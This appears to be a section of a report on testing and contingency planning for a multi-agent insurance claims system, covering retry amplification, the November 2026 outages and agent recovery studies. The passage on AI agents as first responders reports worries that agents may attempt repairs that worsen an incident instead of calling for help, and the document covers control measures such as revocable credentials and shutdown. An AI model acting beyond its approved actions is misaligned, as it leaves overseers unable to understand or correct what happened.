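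Measured drift can trigger a retest when no one has announced a change, but the team has to choose a threshold. Suppose the system normally gets 10% of decisions wrong, and staff check a random sample of 200 every week. If 29 or more wrong decisions trigger a retest, the team has about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm in any year. If the error rate rises to 15%, the team will notice in under two weeks on average. Raising the threshold to 35 cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 4%, but the team will then take more than five weeks on average to notice the same rise.

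This calculation can help a team balance false alarms against delay, but it doesn't establish how much drift makes an earlier test of the whole system unreliable. Nobody appears to have validated such a threshold for systems of agents. Richard and colleagues note more generally that some available methods haven't been validated for these systems, and that some kinds of evidence have no candidate method. Until there is better evidence, the insurer could base its threshold on the harm a delay would cause, and also retest at fixed intervals.

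### What official guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also treats testing as continuous work. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. It says testers should join a project early, while developers are still refining the model and people are still deciding how to use the system. Requirements must be testable in practice, meaning that someone can design a workable set of tests for them. The guidebook also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and says teams should test for emergent behaviour and for how well people and machines work together.

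The guidebook concentrates on machine learning and leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions, so it offers limited help with language-model agents. It treats AI that follows human-written rules as ordinary software, which poses no special difficulty in moving from component to system level. That is a reasonable way to divide topics between guidebooks, but teams should still test the trained parts together with the ordinary software around them, since that software is where the trouble at Cloudflare began.

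Newer guidance covers the safety of the tests themselves in more detail. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026 for organisations that test agents' security skills. The guide recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends giving agents temporary credentials that staff can revoke quickly and testing the emergency shutdown, and it warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. An international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice document on evaluation in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

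The Australian guidance does not cover systems in live use. The insurer could apply the guidance on credentials and shutdown to a staged release, but it would have to set its own limits on how many customers to expose and when to stop.

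## What should a contingency plan contain, and how is it tested?

A contingency plan sets out how the insurer will notice that part of the live system has failed, keep working without that part and get back to normal. The insurer can reverse a bad staged release by returning to the previous version, but a failure in the live system may leave no working version to return to, and customers with burst pipes will still need an answer.

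### Building the plan from the dependency map

For each component in its dependency matrix, the team can ask what would happen to payments if the component stopped, or if it kept running but gave wrong results. The plan needs an entry for each failure that would have serious effects. The language model is an obvious place to start because both agents run on it.

| | The shared model is unavailable | The shared model is available but wrong |
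|---|---|---|
| Detection signal | Share of the insurer's requests that get no usable reply | Errors on 100 old claims with known answers, rerun every evening |
| Threshold | More than half of requests over five minutes | Five or more of the 100 claims |
| Person with authority | Duty manager, or a named deputy | Duty manager, who may stop all automatic payments without asking anyone |
| Fallback | A second supplier's model, then manual work on urgent claims | The previous model version if the supplier still offers it, otherwise manual work |
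| Recovery time | 15 minutes to switch models; one day for urgent claims | 10 minutes to stop payments; one day to restart urgent ones |
| Way back to normal | Try a few claims, then release the backlog at a controlled rate | Pass the 100 claims, rerun all claims since the last good evening, correct the payments and remove wrong decisions from the fraud classifier's training data |

The team can check whether these invented numbers make sense. Suppose the system normally gets each of the 100 old claims right 99% of the time, and errors are independent. A threshold of five errors then causes about one false alarm a year. If a model update raises the chance of error to 10% per claim, the alarm has a 98% chance of sounding the same evening. At 5% per claim, that chance falls to 56%. The insurer should run this test before it releases the day's payments, so that it can stop the wrong ones. The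 test will miss an update that harms only flood claims if the 100 old claims include no floods.

The alarm must also reach someone by a route that doesn't depend on the failed component. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *微软全球大宕机，AI 怎么又成了背锅侠* (2026) that the chlorine equipment for a German hotel's pool malfunctioned on 13 November 2026. The safety system detected the fault, but it sent its warning by email during a Microsoft outage, and the warning did not reach staff in time. Fifteen guests were injured.

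### What each remedy can and cannot do

A time limit stops one component from waiting indefinitely for another. If the payment service has not confirmed a payment within 30 seconds, the claims software can try again. But if the bank has already paid and only the confirmation was lost, the second attempt pays the customer twice. Engineers usually prevent this by giving a payment the same reference number on every attempt, so that the payment service can ignore repeats.

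A circuit breaker is a small program that counts failures and, above a threshold, stops sending requests for a while. It then lets a few requests through and resumes normal traffic only if they succeed. This gives an overloaded component time to recover, but something else must handle the work in the meantime. If the insurer sends every claim to its reviewers while the breaker blocks the decision agent, the reviewers will receive 1,000 claims a day instead of the usual 100. The breaker also does not protect against a model that promptly returns wrong amounts.

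Rollback restores an earlier version of the software or model, but that version may be unable to read records that the newer one wrote. The plan also needs compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the effects of payments and letters the insurer has already sent. It is easy to pay the rest of an underpaid claim but much harder to get back £2,000 from a customer who has already given it to a plumber, so the plan should specify when the insurer will accept the loss.

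The number of people available limits how many claims can be handled manually. In the earlier example, the reviewers could settle 160 cases a day. Even if they could handle whole claims as quickly as doubtful ones, 840 new claims would go unanswered each day, leaving 1,680 waiting after a two-day outage. The plan therefore has to define which claims are urgent, such as those from families who can't live at home. Reviewers who normally see only hard cases also need practice with ordinary ones.

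The reviewers also limit how quickly the insurer can return to normal. They can settle 160 cases a day, and 10% of claims are doubtful, so the agents can process at most 1,600 claims a day without the reviewers' queue growing. With 1,000 new claims a day, that leaves room for 600 from the backlog, which takes about three days to clear. If the team released the whole backlog on the first day, the reviewers would receive 268 cases, 108 more than they could settle that day.

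A second model supplier is most useful when the first is unavailable. It offers less protection against wrong answers because models from different companies often make the same errors. The insurer has to adapt its prompts to the second model, check that it is allowed to send customers' data there, and reserve enough capacity. If a large supplier fails, many of its customers may switch to the same alternative at once.

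### How retries can multiply load 64 times

Suppose the library that sends requests to the language model makes one call and up to three retries. If all four fail, the decision agent repeats the whole step up to three times. If those attempts also fail, the claims software restarts the claim up to three times. With up to four attempts at each layer, one claim can generate 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

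Together, the three layers act like one loop that tries up to 64 times and stops at the first success. If each request fails independently with probability f, the average number of requests is

1 + f + f² + … + f⁶³ = (1 − f⁶⁴)/(1 − f)

| Share of requests that fail | Average requests with retries at three layers | Average requests with retries at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
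| 90% | 10 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 64 | 4 |

A team that injects faults into 10% of requests will see almost no difference between the two designs. The extra load appears when nearly every request fails, which is when the supplier can least cope with it. The retries then create a new dependency between the agents, because both share the supplier's request limit.

The simplest solution is to retry at only one layer. Engineers can also lengthen the wait after each failure and add a random delay, so that thousands of clients don't retry at the same moment. Another option is a retry budget, which caps retries at, for example, a tenth of the number of first attempts, so that they add at most 10% to the load.

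### The outages of November 2026

Four large American organisations had technical failures within five days in November 2026. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) and *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) report the causes the organisations gave.

| Organisation | Date | What it blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | A months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |
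| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug in a hardware system on its own premises |
| United Airlines | 16 November | A technology problem |

Microsoft's failure is the most instructive for contingency planning. Its email service, Exchange Online, depends on gateway servers that handle connections from users. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes how three conditions together exposed a hidden defect in the servers' Windows configuration. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

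Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) describes an outage using internet traffic measurements and an account by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more. Teams had switched over from another gateway about fifteen hours earlier, so a fallback for one service had added load to another. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the rest, and more than 80% eventually stopped responding. If demand had stayed the same, the remaining fifth would have carried five times their usual load.

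A code change had introduced the bug in July, but Microsoft's load tests ran on servers with fewer processor cores, where the bug did not appear. Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026) adds that the simulated traffic also differed from real traffic. A laboratory test that combined all three conditions might therefore still have passed.

Lamanna explained that waiting traffic then hindered the recovery by overwhelming servers as soon as they returned. Infoblox's measurements fit this account. Email programs and phones kept retrying, which raised connection attempts to as much as 68% above the expected level, while responses fell to about 73% below it. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which overload keeps a system down after the original fault has gone. Microsoft had partitioned its network to contain failures, but the partitions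 did not stop this one, and its automated recovery was not designed for so many unresponsive servers. Engineers applied the fix to large groups of servers at once, sometimes more than half of a region, presumably so that the waiting clients would not all connect to a few restored servers.

The length of the outage depends on how its end is defined. Infoblox counted almost 18 hours from the collapse in traffic until service began to return. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's final report, gives almost 24 hours of impact and another 12 before Microsoft declared the incident resolved. The insurer's plan should therefore state whether "recovered" means that the model is responding again or that the last delayed customer has received a decision.

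The FAA's response shows the value of stopping new work early. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. The FAA halted departures, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air all landed safely because some radio and radar channels still worked. The network stabilised when its operator, L3Harris, blocked two sites that were sending excess traffic. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) blamed a network update, but the FAA was still investigating the root cause three days later. The insurer could similarly tell customers with minor damage to wait while it finishes the urgent claims.

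### Did AI cause these outages?

In *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, Allen (2026) blames the outages on executives who replace experienced developers with AI-generated code. Walker reports that the US homeland security secretary also suggested that AI systems that can write and change code might be contributing.

Several experts Walker interviewed were doubtful. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said the incidents had little in common and called cascading failures a "decades-old phenomenon". Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, warned that people tend to see patterns in coincidences. Americans did file nearly six million problem reports with the website Downdetector in the week to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Microsoft also ruled out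 AI and agents as the cause of its failure, according to 爱范儿.

AI may still have played an indirect part. Walker notes that organisations are hurrying to repair old software because AI models can find weaknesses quickly, and that AI produces new code faster than people can review it. David Woods, a systems engineer, said organisations were cutting out cross-checks and stress tests. These pressures could make bugs more common, but they don't show what caused any particular bug. An overloaded server fails the same way whether a person or an AI wrote its code, so the insurer needs protection against cascades in either case.

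### Automatic recovery among agents

Multi-agent systems can make some repairs themselves. In an October 2026 study of message faults, Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection across 1,098 runs. Execution protection resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether the information an agent receives is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

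Without protection, 106 of the runs failed. Execution protection alone rescued 67.9% of these, and evidence protection alone rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Execution protection raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when messages went missing or arrived twice, and evidence protection raised it from 55.6% to 100% when evidence arrived incomplete. The 100% rates partly reflect the choice of faults, since each protection addressed faults the researchers had injected. In a separate test on forum tasks, evidence protection raised success to only 77.8%, but runs without faults did no better.

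Evidence protection needs a source that the fault hasn't reached. In the sequential topology, the two protections together rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, and none when the fault also affected the replacements. If the insurer's policy database is out of date, the team would need another source, such as the copy the customer received.

The protection can also use fewer web requests. Fetching the evidence again only after a failed check, instead of every time, saved two requests per fault-free run, or 13% to 15% of the total, without lowering the success rate.

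*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, November 2026) describes a system that replaces agents that perform badly. Each agent has a small supervising program, called a proxy, which checks other agents' work against the requirements of their roles and requests corrections. If an agent takes too long or keeps failing the checks, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with a revised description of the role.

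The researchers tested MA-Mesh on software development, tool use and science questions while stopping agents at random and corrupting their prompts or outputs. Its accuracy was on average 32.5 percentage points higher than that of C+I, an earlier method that adds agents to challenge and inspect the others' work. On web development, MA-Mesh completed 59.7% of tasks without faults and 49.8% with all the faults combined. With the same faults, removing the checks lowered the completion rate to 17.6%, removing the replacements lowered it to 4.1%, and removing both lowered it to zero.

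Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent stay available, and their main experiments used only one model, GPT-4.1 mini. If the insurer used the same design and its model supplier failed, the replacement agents would fail along with the originals. The design is better suited to handling a stuck or confused agent than the two failures in the plan above.

### AI agents as first responders

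Some engineers want agents to handle failures of the whole service as well. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on it. Tane argues that agents can already do most of the work of engineers on call. The agents would investigate each alert, fix what they could, and wake a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. This could shorten many routine incidents and spare people minor alarms at night.

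Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents but worries that, when they can't, they may attempt repairs that make the incident worse instead of asking for help. The people who step in would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. He points to incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, an AI company, in which agents pursued their goals in ways people had not expected. More capable models might solve more incidents, but he doubts their behaviour will become easier to predict.

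Tane's case is strongest for common faults with known, reversible remedies, and Hochstein's for rare faults that affect several components. The insurer could therefore let an agent read all the records but take only a few approved actions, such as switching to the second supplier. After one failed attempt, the agent would have to stop and call the duty manager, who would need a way to revoke its permissions immediately. The agent should also run on a different supplier's model from the claims agents, or one outage could stop them all.

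### Rehearsing the plan

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the plan talk through a failure together. The facilitator might announce that the model stopped answering at 9:05 on a Monday and ask who notices, who decides and where the phone numbers are. The exercise takes a morning and can reveal that the manager and her deputy are both on holiday, but it can't show whether the second supplier's model reads the claims correctly.

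The team can rehearse the plan by switching the first model off in a copy of the system, then in the live system at a quiet time. It should time each step and process enough claims to check the results as well as the connection. The rehearsal should include the return to normal with a realistic backlog, because restarting the model with no claims waiting will miss the problem that delayed Microsoft's recovery.

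Frequent rehearsals help because fallbacks stop working without anyone noticing, for example when a password expires. Suppose this happens at random, once a year on average, and every rehearsal finds and repairs the problem. If rehearsals are T years apart, the average chance that the fallback works when the insurer needs it is

(1 − e^(−T))/T

That is 63% with yearly rehearsals, 88% with quarterly ones and 96% with monthly ones.

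Real rehearsals miss some problems, so these figures are optimistic. The harm that rehearsals prevent is also hard to measure, because organisations that rehearse may be more careful in other ways and prevented outages leave no record. The main evidence for rehearsals is the faults they uncover. Rehearsals can also cause failures. According to 爱范儿, a backup test by Workday, which supplies personnel software, put some companies' systems out of action in the same week as the Microsoft outage. A live rehearsal therefore needs the same limits as any other live experiment.

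### What the rules require

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, first released in January 2023, recommends that organisations have contingency processes for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from other companies. It also recommends assigning responsibility for overriding or switching off an AI system that does not behave as intended, and including recovery in monitoring plans. It does not specify recovery times or how often to rehearse.

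Financial rules are stricter. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, requires them to set recovery objectives for their functions. They must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and also after substantial changes to the systems that support critical functions. All but the smallest firms must include switching from the main systems to the backups in these tests. Insurers also need a strategy for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. A hosted language model that decides claims would probably count as supporting such a function.

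UK regulators require larger insurers to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the greatest disruption they could accept. Since March 2025, these insurers have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. For the claims system, the limit could be that no family waits more than two days for emergency accommodation. A supplier's promise that its model will be available 99.9% of the time does not establish that the insurer can meet this limit, because the model may produce wrong outputs while it is available.
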